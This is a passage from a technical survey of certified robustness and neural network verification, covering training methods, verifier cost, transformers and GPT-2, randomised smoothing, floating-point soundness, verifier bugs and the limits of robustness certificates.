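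To measure the effect of tuning on the test set, they repeated the search on CIFAR-10, choosing the settings on a held-out fifth of the training images and using the test set only at the end. At 2/255, every front found this way was strictly worse than the one tuned on the test set. At 8/255, the same was true in almost all cases. Training on fewer images can also lower accuracy, so test-set tuning may not explain the whole gap.

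The certificates for individual images remain valid, because a proof doesn't depend on how anyone chose the settings. The inflation affects only the percentages and any predictions based on them about how often a new image can be certified.

Kaulen and colleagues retrained their selected networks with three random seeds and found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points. They therefore treat smaller differences from earlier work as insignificant, and most of the differences in certified accuracy at 8/255 are below 0.5 points.

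### The cost of verification

With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours, and verifying the SABR networks took 1,585 hours. Each run used an H100 graphics card. A limit of 100 seconds cut the totals to 208 and 227 hours without changing which networks were on the front. For TinyImageNet, the limit had to be 250 seconds to keep the same networks on the front.

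Researchers who only want to rank training methods can therefore stop the verifier early, but someone who needs a guarantee for a particular image may have to let it run longer. Kaulen and colleagues argue that certified training should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of gaining a few more certificates through longer time limits.

### Adversarial distillation

Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT, which trains a student network to learn from an adversarially trained teacher, has the highest certified accuracy on every task among the ReLU networks they compare. Comparing each student with its teacher also indicates how much accuracy a robust network loses when it is made certifiable.

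| Task | Teacher: standard | Teacher: under attack | Student: standard | Student: under attack | Student: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

For each teacher, the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. The students' accuracy under attack is only 2 to 5 points lower than the teachers', and nearly all the images they still classify correctly under attack are certified. Their standard accuracy drops more, by almost 20 points at 8/255.

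It is less clear whether distillation improves on a well-tuned MTL-IBP. AD-CERT leads the best earlier ReLU result in the comparison by 0.3 to 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which is within the variation Kaulen and colleagues saw between seeds. Melis and colleagues took the MTL-IBP figures from Mao and colleagues, and later tuning has improved on them. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network in the competition report has higher standard accuracy (83.54%) and certified accuracy (66.04%) than AD-CERT. On TinyImageNet, the network found by Kaulen and colleagues has 2.5 points more certified accuracy than AD-CERT and almost the same standard accuracy. AD-CERT might improve as much with an equally thorough search.

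CC-DIST matches the teacher's internal features instead of its outputs. In its original publication, it reached 81.55% standard and 64.60% certified accuracy at 2/255. When Melis and colleagues trained networks with both methods, using the same teacher and settings, CC-DIST averaged 1.7 points higher standard accuracy and 3.5 points lower certified accuracy than AD-CERT. The settings had been tuned for AD-CERT, which may have put CC-DIST at a disadvantage.

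At 8/255, SortNet, a network without ReLUs, reached the highest certified accuracy in the comparison, 40.39%, about 4.5 points above AD-CERT. Its standard accuracy was 54.84%. SortNet's outputs can never change by more than the largest change to any input value, so the margin between its top two outputs gives a radius within which the prediction cannot change. At smaller radii, SortNet certified 56.94% of CIFAR-10 images and 18.18% of TinyImageNet images, far fewer than the best ReLU networks.

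## Limits of size, depth and architecture

Most networks that researchers use to compare certified training methods have seven layers and ten to twenty million parameters. On larger or different networks, a verifier can run out of memory or time before it computes the bounds, or it can finish but return bounds too wide to prove anything. IBP usually reaches the second limit first. It takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so it can compute bounds for nearly any network that fits on a graphics card, but these bounds are useless on a deep network without certified training. Linear bound methods and branch and bound give tighter bounds but usually run out of memory or time first.

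### Memory

CROWN needs much more memory than IBP, which stores two numbers per unit. To bound the inputs of one layer, CROWN writes each of them as a linear function of the units in an earlier layer, so it stores a coefficient for every pair of units. For two layers of 10,000 units, this takes 100 million coefficients, or about 400 megabytes, for the lower bounds alone. Each example in a batch needs its own set.

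*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, published in June 2026 by Sergei Vorobyov and Eugene Ilyushin, tests two ways of sharing this load between two graphics cards. Tensor parallelism gives each card half of every weight matrix and half of the coefficients. It cut peak memory per card from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes on a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units, whose weights alone take about 4 gigabytes.

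Deeper networks cause a problem because CROWN needs an interval for the input of every ReLU before it can choose the lines that bound that ReLU. Computing these intervals with CROWN would force the cards to exchange data at every step, so the program uses IBP for the ReLUs inside the divided parts. The table shows how much the resulting final bounds differ from those computed on a single card, for MNIST networks at ε = 0.02.

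| Network | Change in lower bound | Change in upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 256 units | below 0.0000001 | below 0.0000001 |
| 4 layers of 256 units | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 layers of 256 units, from the competition | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| 6 layers of 256 units, from the competition | 792 | 750 |

The bounds remained sound in every case. But on the deepest network, saving memory reduced the lower bound by several hundred, and a bound that loose will almost never prove a positive margin.

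Fully sharded data parallelism avoids this by dividing only the stored weights. The cards assemble the full weight matrix just before a layer needs it and delete it afterwards. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks, a smaller saving because each card still holds all the coefficients.

In branch and bound, the main memory problem is α-CROWN's slopes, not the weights or these coefficients. α-CROWN keeps a separate slope for each ReLU, each property and each case in the current batch. For the six-layer MNIST network, the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes when the verifier processed 4,096 cases at once. Dividing the weights between two cards saved no memory and added 4 megabytes of overhead to each card. A batch of 512 cases needed only 212 megabytes, but smaller batches mean more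 rounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin have not yet tried dividing the slopes between cards, which they name as the next step.

### Large networks in the competition

The 2026 competition included networks far larger than those used to compare training methods. The table, based on figures from Ladner and colleagues, counts both proofs and counterexamples found by the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Queries settled |
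|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators with a checking network | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

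The number of parameters does not determine whether verification succeeds. If a network has only two or five inputs, a verifier can split the input set into small boxes until the bounds are tight, even when the network is very large.

VGG-16 classifies full-size ImageNet photographs. The VGG-16 benchmark has 18 queries, which range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of them in 9 to 26 seconds each and the other three in 1,051 to 1,103 seconds each. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. A small change to a few pixels tends to leave most ReLUs stable, which makes the network almost linear over the perturbation set and the linear bounds almost exact. These proofs do not show that VGG-16 is robust at the radii used for CIFAR-10, because the benchmark's description gives no radii and 18 selected queries do not measure certified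 accuracy.

The residual networks have 17 to 19 convolutional layers, which shows that a network can be much deeper than CNN7 and still be verifiable. However, they were trained with CROWN bounds, so their weights already suited the verifier. The benchmark also leaves out images that plain CROWN could certify, so its success rates are lower than they would be on a random sample.

α,β-CROWN performed worst on the smallest networks in the table, two vision transformers. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, relates the parts of its input to one another through a mechanism called attention. In a vision transformer, those parts are patches of an image. One of the two networks has two layers and the other three, with three attention units per layer, and both classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The benchmark excludes images for which an attack had succeeded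 or CROWN had easily found a proof. On the remaining 200, at a radius of 1/255 and with 100 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 123, Vibecheck for 111 and PyRAT for 70.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 in about a second each. This result may be wrong, because the benchmark contains almost no queries with known counterexamples and so could not expose false proofs, a limitation noted in its description. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

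Memory is a problem for transformers too. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran branch and bound on a transformer with 0.3 megabytes of weights and measured peak memory use of about 1 gigabyte per card.

### Why transformers are hard to bound

Attention multiplies uncertain values by each other, whereas a ReLU network multiplies them only by fixed weights. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position in the input. The score between two positions is the dot product of one position's query and the other's key. Both vectors depend on the input, so the score is not linear in the input even before any activation function is applied.

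A verifier can still enclose a product xy between linear functions. If x is at least l_x and y is at least l_y, then

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y,

because the difference between the two sides is (x − l_x)(y − l_y), which is never negative. The bound is exact when x or y is at its lower end. At the opposite corner, its error equals the width of x's interval times the width of y's. Two intervals of width 0.1 give an error of at most 0.01, while two of width 2 give an error of up to 4. In the language model GPT-2, each attention score adds up 64 such products, so wide intervals in one layer quickly become much wider in the next.

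**Softmax** then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With two scores s₁ and s₂, the weight of the first position is

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)).

Suppose the scores s₁ and s₂ both lie in [−1, 1]. Plain interval arithmetic bounds the weight exp(s₁)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) between 0.07 and 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1. It treats the exp(s₁) in the numerator and the one in the denominator as unrelated, which is the dependency problem again. Writing the weight as 1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)) makes each score appear only once and gives the exact range, [0.12, 0.88].

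Even when the range of each attention weight is exact, interval arithmetic ignores the constraint that the weights add up to 1. Attention uses the weights to average the value vectors, so if both values equal 5, the average is 5 whatever the weights are. Interval arithmetic multiplies each weight's range by 5 and adds the results, which gives [1.2, 8.8].

Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025), in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, point out that ordinary zonotopes cannot represent softmax precisely. Hybrid constrained zonotopes, which have linear constraints and two-valued error terms, are more expressive, but existing versions need a slow mixed-integer solver. Winninger and colleagues instead use Lagrangian duality, which replaces constraints with adjustable penalties.

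**Layer normalisation** subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. Each output entry therefore depends on every input entry and is divided by an uncertain number. For a vector with one entry in [0.5, 1.5] and the other in [−0.5, 0.5], the standard deviation is half the distance between the two entries, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Dividing by an interval that includes zero gives no finite bound, even though the normalised entries are 1 and −1 whenever the two inputs differ. Practical versions add a small constant to prevent division by zero, which makes the bound finite but still very large.

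The vision transformers in the competition use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. After training, batch normalisation shifts and scales its inputs by fixed amounts, so it is an affine layer. The results for these transformers therefore come from an architecture already simplified for the verifier, and the models are also very small.

Like transformers, networks that use the sign function are difficult to verify. The function returns −1 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones, so it turns even the interval [−0.001, 0.001] into [−1, 1]. The competition included traffic-sign classifiers that use it. The tools found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries and proved none of the other nine.

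### Changes to words

Text needs a different perturbation set from images, one made of substitutions rather than small changes to pixels. A language model first converts each word or part of a word into a vector of numbers, its embedding. In 2019, Robin Jia and co-workers used IBP to certify text classifiers against word substitutions, and Po-Sen Huang and co-workers published a similar IBP method for word or character substitutions. For each word, one takes the smallest box containing its embedding and those of its permitted substitutes, then passes all the boxes through the network together.

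One pass therefore covers every version of a text, more than 10^95 versions for 100 words with eight substitutes each. However, each box also contains vectors that correspond to no word. If three words have the embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), their box includes (1, 1). IBP must cover that point too, and may fail to certify a text because of it.

The competition's safeNLP benchmark uses boxes around whole sentences instead. It starts from questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, or whether a medical query is serious. Variants were produced by changing characters, changing words, and rewriting the sentence with a language model. An existing model, Sentence-BERT, converted each variant to a vector, which was then reduced to 30 numbers. Verifiers must check whether a small classifier, with one hidden layer of 128 units, gives the same answer throughout the smallest box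 around the variants of one sentence.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A proof here covers the small classifier but not the much larger model that produces the vectors. It also covers a new rewording only if its vector lies inside the box. A counterexample, in turn, is a vector that the classifier gets wrong, and there may be no sentence that produces it.

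### From small transformers to GPT-2

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, a zonotope method for transformers. Its abstract domain, the multi-norm zonotope, can represent a limit on the total size of a change as well as a separate limit on each coordinate. It adds to the ordinary error terms a group whose squares must sum to at most 1.

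A joint limit on the error terms gives a narrower interval than separate limits on each term. Suppose two error terms affect a unit with coefficients 3 and 4. If each term varies independently between −1 and 1, the interval's radius is 3 + 4 = 7. If the squares of the terms sum to at most 1, the radius is √(3² + 4²) = 5. With 128 equal coefficients, treating jointly limited terms as independent would make the interval about 11 times too wide. DeepT handles both synonym substitutions and limited changes to embeddings.

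Later research covers pretrained language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes claims about a model's internal attention that researchers have checked on a single input and tries to prove them for a neighbourhood of that input. It then extends the method to the model's output, analysing whether BERT-tiny, a very small language model, still classifies a sentence the same way. This analysis uses 100 inputs of eight tokens (words or parts of words) each.

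For the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the property is that the token the model ranks first as the next one stays first throughout the neighbourhood. The proof has to rule out all the other tokens in a vocabulary of 50,257. Propagating a zonotope to every score would take too much computation, so the method has two parts:

1. For the 20 tokens with the highest scores, it builds a zonotope with shared error terms from the derivatives of the scores.
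2. For every other token c, it uses the fact that the score is the product of the last hidden vector h and a fixed vector w_c. If h moves by a distance of at most r, the score changes by at most r times the length of w_c.

For example, if h moves by at most 0.1 and w_c has length 3, the score of token c can rise by at most 0.3. A token whose score starts well below the highest score therefore needs no zonotope. The evaluation used 50 inputs at each radius.

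This proof covers a full pretrained language model, but the property it proves is narrow. It applies to one next token after one given text, so a reply of 200 tokens would need 200 such proofs. It covers a continuous neighbourhood of numerical inputs, which may contain no other actual text if the radius is small. It does not show whether the first-ranked token is a good one.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also applies zonotopes to language models, using the tool CORA. The NeuralSAT team is doing similar work. Ladner and colleagues list ZonoGPT, a September 2026 paper on an abstract domain for large GPT models, among the team's publications.

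### Contexts of any length

Most verifiers for text models analyse inputs of a fixed length, and the computation grows with that length. State-space models such as Mamba may allow better verification because they process text one token at a time and keep a state of fixed size. IBP can therefore compute bounds for them with a constant amount of computation per token. Xie and Alanwar study when these bounds stay useful at any text length.

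Each number h in the state of a Mamba layer follows the rule

new h = a × old h + u,

where a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, and u is the new contribution. Both depend on the last few tokens but not on h. IBP first computes intervals for a and u at each step, then updates the interval for h.

Suppose that at every step a lies in [0.5, 0.8], u lies in [1, 2], and h starts at 0. The interval for h is [1, 2] after one step and [1.5, 3.6] after two. These ends are exact, because the smallest a and u at every step give the lower end and the largest give the upper end. The interval approaches [2, 10] and never extends beyond 10, however many tokens the model reads. Xie and Alanwar prove that, given the intervals for a and u, boxes add no looseness from one step to the next when the state updates coordinate by coordinate with non-negative factors.

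The condition matters because a and u depend on the same tokens in a real network, so they may never reach their extremes together, and their intervals can be loose to begin with. This loss of precision was large in ordinarily trained models. The theorem only rules out further loss from the repeated update itself.

Some other state-space models rotate their state at each step, which triggers the wrapping effect. In their two-dimensional example of that effect, the IBP box grew without limit although the true state stayed close to the origin. Xie and Alanwar replace the box with a disk. Rotating a disk does not change its radius, so the only changes are the shrinking by 15% and the new input of size up to 0.71ε:

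new radius = 0.85 × old radius + 0.71ε.

This never exceeds about 4.7ε, the same limit as for the true state. In general, when the rotation and shrinking factor do not depend on the input, the disk's radius is at most π/2 times the greatest distance the state can reach from the disk's centre. If the rotation is uncertain, no such constant exists.

Older recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, use the previous state to compute how much of it to keep. Neither boxes nor disks solve the problem for these networks. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM with two hidden units whose possible states shrink to a single point as ε goes to zero. But for every positive ε, the IBP box eventually grows to a width of at least 0.94, out of a possible 2. Zonotopes with more error terms gave informative bounds for longer texts but required more computation.

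For Mamba-type models, the bounded intervals yield certificates for a document that follows any number of copies of a block of text, including none, even if an attacker perturbs each copy differently. The method computes a box that contains the state after any number of copies, then runs IBP on the document from that box. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of copies. A variant covers every context made up of tokens from a given set, but in the experiments it was informative mainly when the set had only one token, so the guarantee for any length does not extend to arbitrary text.

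Training for such certificates is difficult because parts of a model's state may fade very slowly. If a is 0.999, an input's effect lasts for roughly 1,000 tokens, so training on 100-token texts reveals little about what eventually happens to it. Xie and Alanwar therefore put the certificate for any number of copies into the training loss. On one task, small models of minGRU, a simpler type, had standard accuracy above 80% in every run and kept nearly all their certificates when the context was added. Mamba's standard accuracy fell below 78% in two of three runs.

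### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image, avoids both limits by not bounding the network's internal values at all. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter derived the standard guarantee in 2019. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the winning class has a probability of at least p > 1/2, the answer cannot change within a distance of

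R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.96, R is about 0.44. The distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The formula does not depend on the classifier's layers, activations or weights, so it applies to any classifier that can be run enough times. Cohen and co-workers used a standard 50-layer network to reach 49% certified accuracy on full-size ImageNet photographs at R = 0.5. In the same year, IBP certified 6% of much smaller ImageNet pictures, though for a different perturbation set.

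In return, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. The method can't compute p exactly, so it estimates a lower bound from samples, often 100,000 of them. At the usual confidence level of 99.9%, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of resting on a false lower bound. The guarantee also applies to the majority vote, not to the original network. Each decision requires running the network many times, while a network with an IBP certificate needs only one ordinary run.

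The Euclidean distance also explains why smoothing does badly when every pixel may change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by ε moves the image by ε√3072, or about 55ε. At ε = 2/255 this distance is 0.43, which smoothing with σ = 0.25 can certify if the winning class gets about 96% of the votes. At 8/255 it is 1.74, and the same share of votes requires σ = 1. That standard deviation equals the whole range from black to white, so few images remain recognisable.

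According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier NNV and its successor n2v include a method based on conformal prediction, which uses sampled runs to estimate a range for the network's outputs. This method can handle larger networks and inputs than NNV's exact methods, but its guarantees hold only with a stated probability.

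## When a certificate is false or beside the point

A certificate is a proof about a mathematical function, but the program that runs the network computes a slightly different function because computers round their results. The verifier is also a program and may contain bugs. Even a correct certificate covers only the inputs in its perturbation set, which may leave out the inputs that cause problems in practice.

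### Rounding and the order of addition

Neural networks often run in single precision, a floating-point format that keeps 24 binary digits of each number. Just above 2^24, or 16,777,216, the format can represent only even numbers, so the computer rounds 16,777,216 + 1 back to 16,777,216. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

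In exact arithmetic, both equal 1. A layer of a network may add up thousands of products, and Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, report that the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once, among other factors. *TAO* (2025) adds the scheduling of parallel work, which can vary between runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, does not record enough of these details. A verifier therefore cannot determine from an ONNX file exactly which computation will run.

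Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they put a certificate at risk when the worst-case margin is extremely close to zero. In the worked network, the true worst-case margin is 1.5 − 2ε. At ε = 0.6 it is 0.3, about a million times larger than a typical rounding error in single precision. At ε = 0.74999999 it is only 0.00000002, and rounding can make the computed margin zero or negative.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) certified small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with MIPVerify, a complete verifier, and ran them with five implementations of convolution. For each dataset, they took 32 certified test images and changed the brightness until the verifier could only just certify them. They then searched for a permitted perturbation that made the running program misclassify the image, and found one for 82 of the 320 combinations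 of image and implementation. On CIFAR-10, the implementation with the largest rounding errors failed on 25 of the 32 images, and the most reliable one failed on 6.

Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier could certify, so their result does not mean that a quarter of ordinary certificates are false. Looser bounds give some protection. CROWN, which uses such bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the altered ones.

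That protection disappears if an attacker controls the weights. Szász and colleagues distinguish soundness for the theoretical network from soundness for the network as deployed. Many careful verifiers use outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. No rounding occurs in the second sum above, so this method returns [1, 1]. That interval contains the exact result but not the 0 returned by a program that adds in the first order. Szász and colleagues prove that IBP, zonotopes and linear bounds all have this problem when the order of addition can vary.

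They also built versions of an MNIST network that behaved differently depending on the precision or the order of addition. On a graphics card, one version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% one at a time. All eight verifiers they tested, including MN-BaB, β-CROWN, DeepPoly and DeepZ, missed the hidden behaviour in the same two networks. One of those two never misbehaved in the eight environments tested, although a possible order of addition would trigger it. The attack matters most to someone who relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

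For honestly trained networks the danger appears to be small. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and whose developers had formally proved it correct. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin can change. If the input moves at most ε in Euclidean distance, the margin falls by at most Lε, so the certifier accepts an image when its margin exceeds Lε. The proof assumes that the network also calculates exactly.

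Murray found false certificates for all three image networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack refuted no certificate for an ordinary test image. Murray then altered the weights to make the rounding errors about a million times larger. Standard accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but the attack refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates for MNIST and 370 (7.9%) of those for CIFAR-10. The certifier could not detect the difference because the altered networks are almost the same as the originals in exact arithmetic.

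### What it costs to account for rounding

PyRAT uses outward rounding, which protects the verifier's own arithmetic from rounding errors. Murray reports that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV assume exact arithmetic in the network and in their own calculations. The certified accuracies obtained with α,β-CROWN therefore apply, strictly speaking, to an idealised network that computes exactly.

Outward rounding also covers the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order of operations and the same precision as the deployed program. This requires the program to run identically every time, which *TAO* notes slows it down and takes engineering effort. A later change of library or hardware could invalidate the certificates. Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999 guarantees nothing, because no one has shown that the rounding error is smaller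 than that margin.

Another option is to write the network as a C program and verify the code itself. This settles many details that ONNX leaves open, but Murray reports that the largest network in one such benchmark had 170,000 parameters and that the verifiers solved few of its queries.

**Quantised networks** restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed numbers, so every exact sum of products is a multiple of a known step. If the step is 0.01 and the program's error is below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 restores the exact value (a computed 0.4993 becomes 0.50), and the verifier and the program agree completely. However, Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied robust training much less for quantised networks than for ordinary ones. The most extreme kind, with only two possible values, can also be hard to verify, as were the traffic-sign classifiers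 in the 2026 competition.

**Floating-point-aware certificates** add an allowance for rounding to the check. Murray's version accepts an image only if

margin − Lε − E > 0,

where E bounds the effect of rounding on the margin, both at the image and everywhere else in the perturbation set. With a margin of 0.8, Lε = 0.5 and E = 0.1, the image passes with 0.2 to spare. Running the network once in double precision gives measurements that can safely reduce E.

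The table gives results for this method, using those measurements, and for GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics cards that also accounts for rounding. The two methods use different perturbation sets, so the useful comparison is between exact arithmetic and single precision within each method.

| Certified accuracy | Murray, exact | Murray, single precision | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, single precision |
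|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 0.02% |

GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance for every product it computes, and these allowances compound from layer to layer. Murray's method adds a single allowance to the final margin. This still lowers certified accuracy considerably on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are large compared with the radius, and without the measurements it drops to 16.96%. Neither method lost any certificates by accounting for rounding in double precision, but neither could certify anything in half precision.

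Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the Python certifier used in the experiments has no machine-checked proof. The earlier, formally verified certifier takes tens of hours for a CIFAR-10 calculation that Murray's program completes in 19.5 seconds. Formal verification guarantees only the stated theorem. The earlier certifier's theorem covers only networks computed in exact arithmetic, so Murray's counterexamples to that certifier do not contradict its proof.

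### Mistakes in the verifier

Developers usually look for errors by comparing verifiers. If one tool reports a proof and another finds a counterexample, the proof is wrong. But if the other tools find neither a proof nor a counterexample, the comparison can't show whether the proof is correct. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every query on a set of vision transformers. The organisers later found that these results were unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT's 200 proofs on vision transformers in 2026 may also be unsound.

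Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, created queries with known answers by hiding counterexamples in 26 small networks. For each counterexample, they chose a point near the edge of the perturbation set and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while using adversarial training to make the network classify the surrounding points correctly. They kept only the 206 counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, including PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. Any proof a verifier reports for one of these queries is false.

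Three of the four verifiers tested reported false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of an image with their averages. Both tools rely on the same library, which computed bounds as if neighbouring patches never overlapped, so the bounds were wrong when they did. Comparing the two tools would not have exposed the error, because they shared it. The library's developers have since fixed it. The 2023 version of Marabou also reported false proofs, mostly for vision transformers, and the exact cause remains unknown. PyRAT reported no false proofs, but it could not process the transformers.

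The competition has since adopted a version of this test. Kaulen and colleagues report that every query in the 2025 version had a counterexample. The 2026 version also includes properties that hold, so a tool cannot do well by always giving the same answer. A second benchmark consists of 100 logic puzzles with known solutions, translated into networks, half of which have counterexamples.

Ladner and colleagues report how many penalties each tool received in the 2026 main track. The count combines wrong answers with reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample.

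| Tool | Penalties | Tool | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | ACT | 10 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | SobolBox | 2 |
| nnenum | 58 | CORA | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. Most of the penalties probably do not come from false proofs. Agate, an early prototype, received 661 of its penalties on the sentence benchmark, where 662 queries have counterexamples, and it earned no credit for any counterexample in the track. This suggests that it recognised the violations but did not supply valid evidence. False proofs are more serious, because someone may rely on them. Some may be missing from the count, since the organisers can detect a false proof only when they know the answer or another tool finds a valid counterexample.

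The competition also checked counterexamples more strictly in 2026. Earlier rules allowed them to violate the input limits slightly, so contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, the worked network at ε = 0.7499 has a worst-case margin of 0.0002, so the property holds. But if inputs could exceed their limits by 0.001, the point (1, −0.7509) would count as a counterexample, with a margin of −0.0018.

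Under the new rules, the input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output clearly violates the property, the counterexample is valid and overrules any reported proof. If the output misses the required threshold by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but its counterexample cannot overrule another tool's proof. The organisers' software also rounds, so borderline results still depend on which software they chose.

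As an alternative to testing, a verifier can output a proof that a simpler program can check, so users need to trust only the checker. For the worked network, the proof could list the cases from branch and bound and the multiplier β for each. The checker would have to confirm the bound that each multiplier gives, without searching for good slopes, multipliers or splits.

Some verifiers already produce proofs, but Zhou and colleagues note that each proof method is specific to one verifier. Proofs can also be long, since β-CROWN sometimes needs hundreds of thousands of cases for one query. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof for every property a tool reports as proved. The checker would still have to account for rounding in both its own arithmetic and the deployed network.

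### The wrong property

A certificate can be correct and still not make a system safe. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They point out that a certified radius is only a distance within which the predicted class cannot change, although researchers often describe it as the distance within which no adversarial example exists. Researchers can discard certificates for wrong answers in a benchmark because they know the correct label, but when a system is in use, no one knows the label in advance, and the input may already have been attacked.

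Suppose an attacker changes the worked network's input from (1, 0) to (1, −2). The margin falls from 1.5 to −1.5, so the network picks the wrong class. Within a radius of 0.5 around the new input, h₁ is always 0 and h₂ lies between 2 and 4. The margin therefore stays between −2.5 and −0.5, and IBP certifies the wrong answer. Around the original input, IBP could certify the right answer only up to a radius of 0.375, so a larger certified radius does not show that an input is genuine.

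Certificates can help an attacker. If a system reveals the certified radius for an input, the attacker knows that smaller changes will fail and can start searching beyond that radius. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

The perturbation set also leaves out many attacks. At a radius of 8/255, no pixel may change by more than about 3% of the full range. Turning one black pixel white exceeds this limit, even though the rest of the image is unchanged. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can also exceed it along sharp edges, although a person would hardly notice. A certificate for small changes to an image gives no protection against someone who steals the model or hides a backdoor in it during training.

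Cullen and colleagues worry most about the effect on users. They argue that the word "guarantee" may lead people to neglect other protections, so that certificates provide only the appearance of security. They acknowledge the main objection, that partial protection is still an improvement and current tools are meant for technical users, but reply that others will eventually rely on these tools without understanding their limits. The paper supports this prediction by analogy with privacy guarantees and does not measure how people use certified models.

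A certificate around a received input does give information about attacks of limited size. If the original input lies within the certified radius of the received one, the network gives both the same class, so the attack has not changed the decision. In the example above, the attacker had to move the input by 2, far beyond the certified 0.5. The certificate does not show that the decision was right, or that the attacker kept the change within that radius.

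The other reply is to prove a more relevant property. Ladner and colleagues describe several attempts:

- **Camera movement.** The MetaRoom benchmark asks whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves. The researchers computed the range of every pixel over the whole movement and gave these ranges to the verifier as a box. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties and refuted 6. The movements are extremely small, however, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.
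- **Slanted digits.** Another benchmark joins a digit classifier to a second network that generates slanted versions of an image. The verifier varies the inputs that control the slant instead of the pixels. Six tools settled all 72 queries, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, which may differ from real slanted handwriting.
- **Aircraft on the ground.** A third benchmark joins an image generator to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two variables for changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 queries about whether the steering stays close to a simpler model.
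- **Whole operating ranges.** With only a few inputs, a certificate need not be limited to the neighbourhood of a test point. One benchmark covers control tasks with two to six variables and asks whether a safety condition holds in every state within fixed limits. Three tools settled all 12 queries, proving six properties and refuting six.

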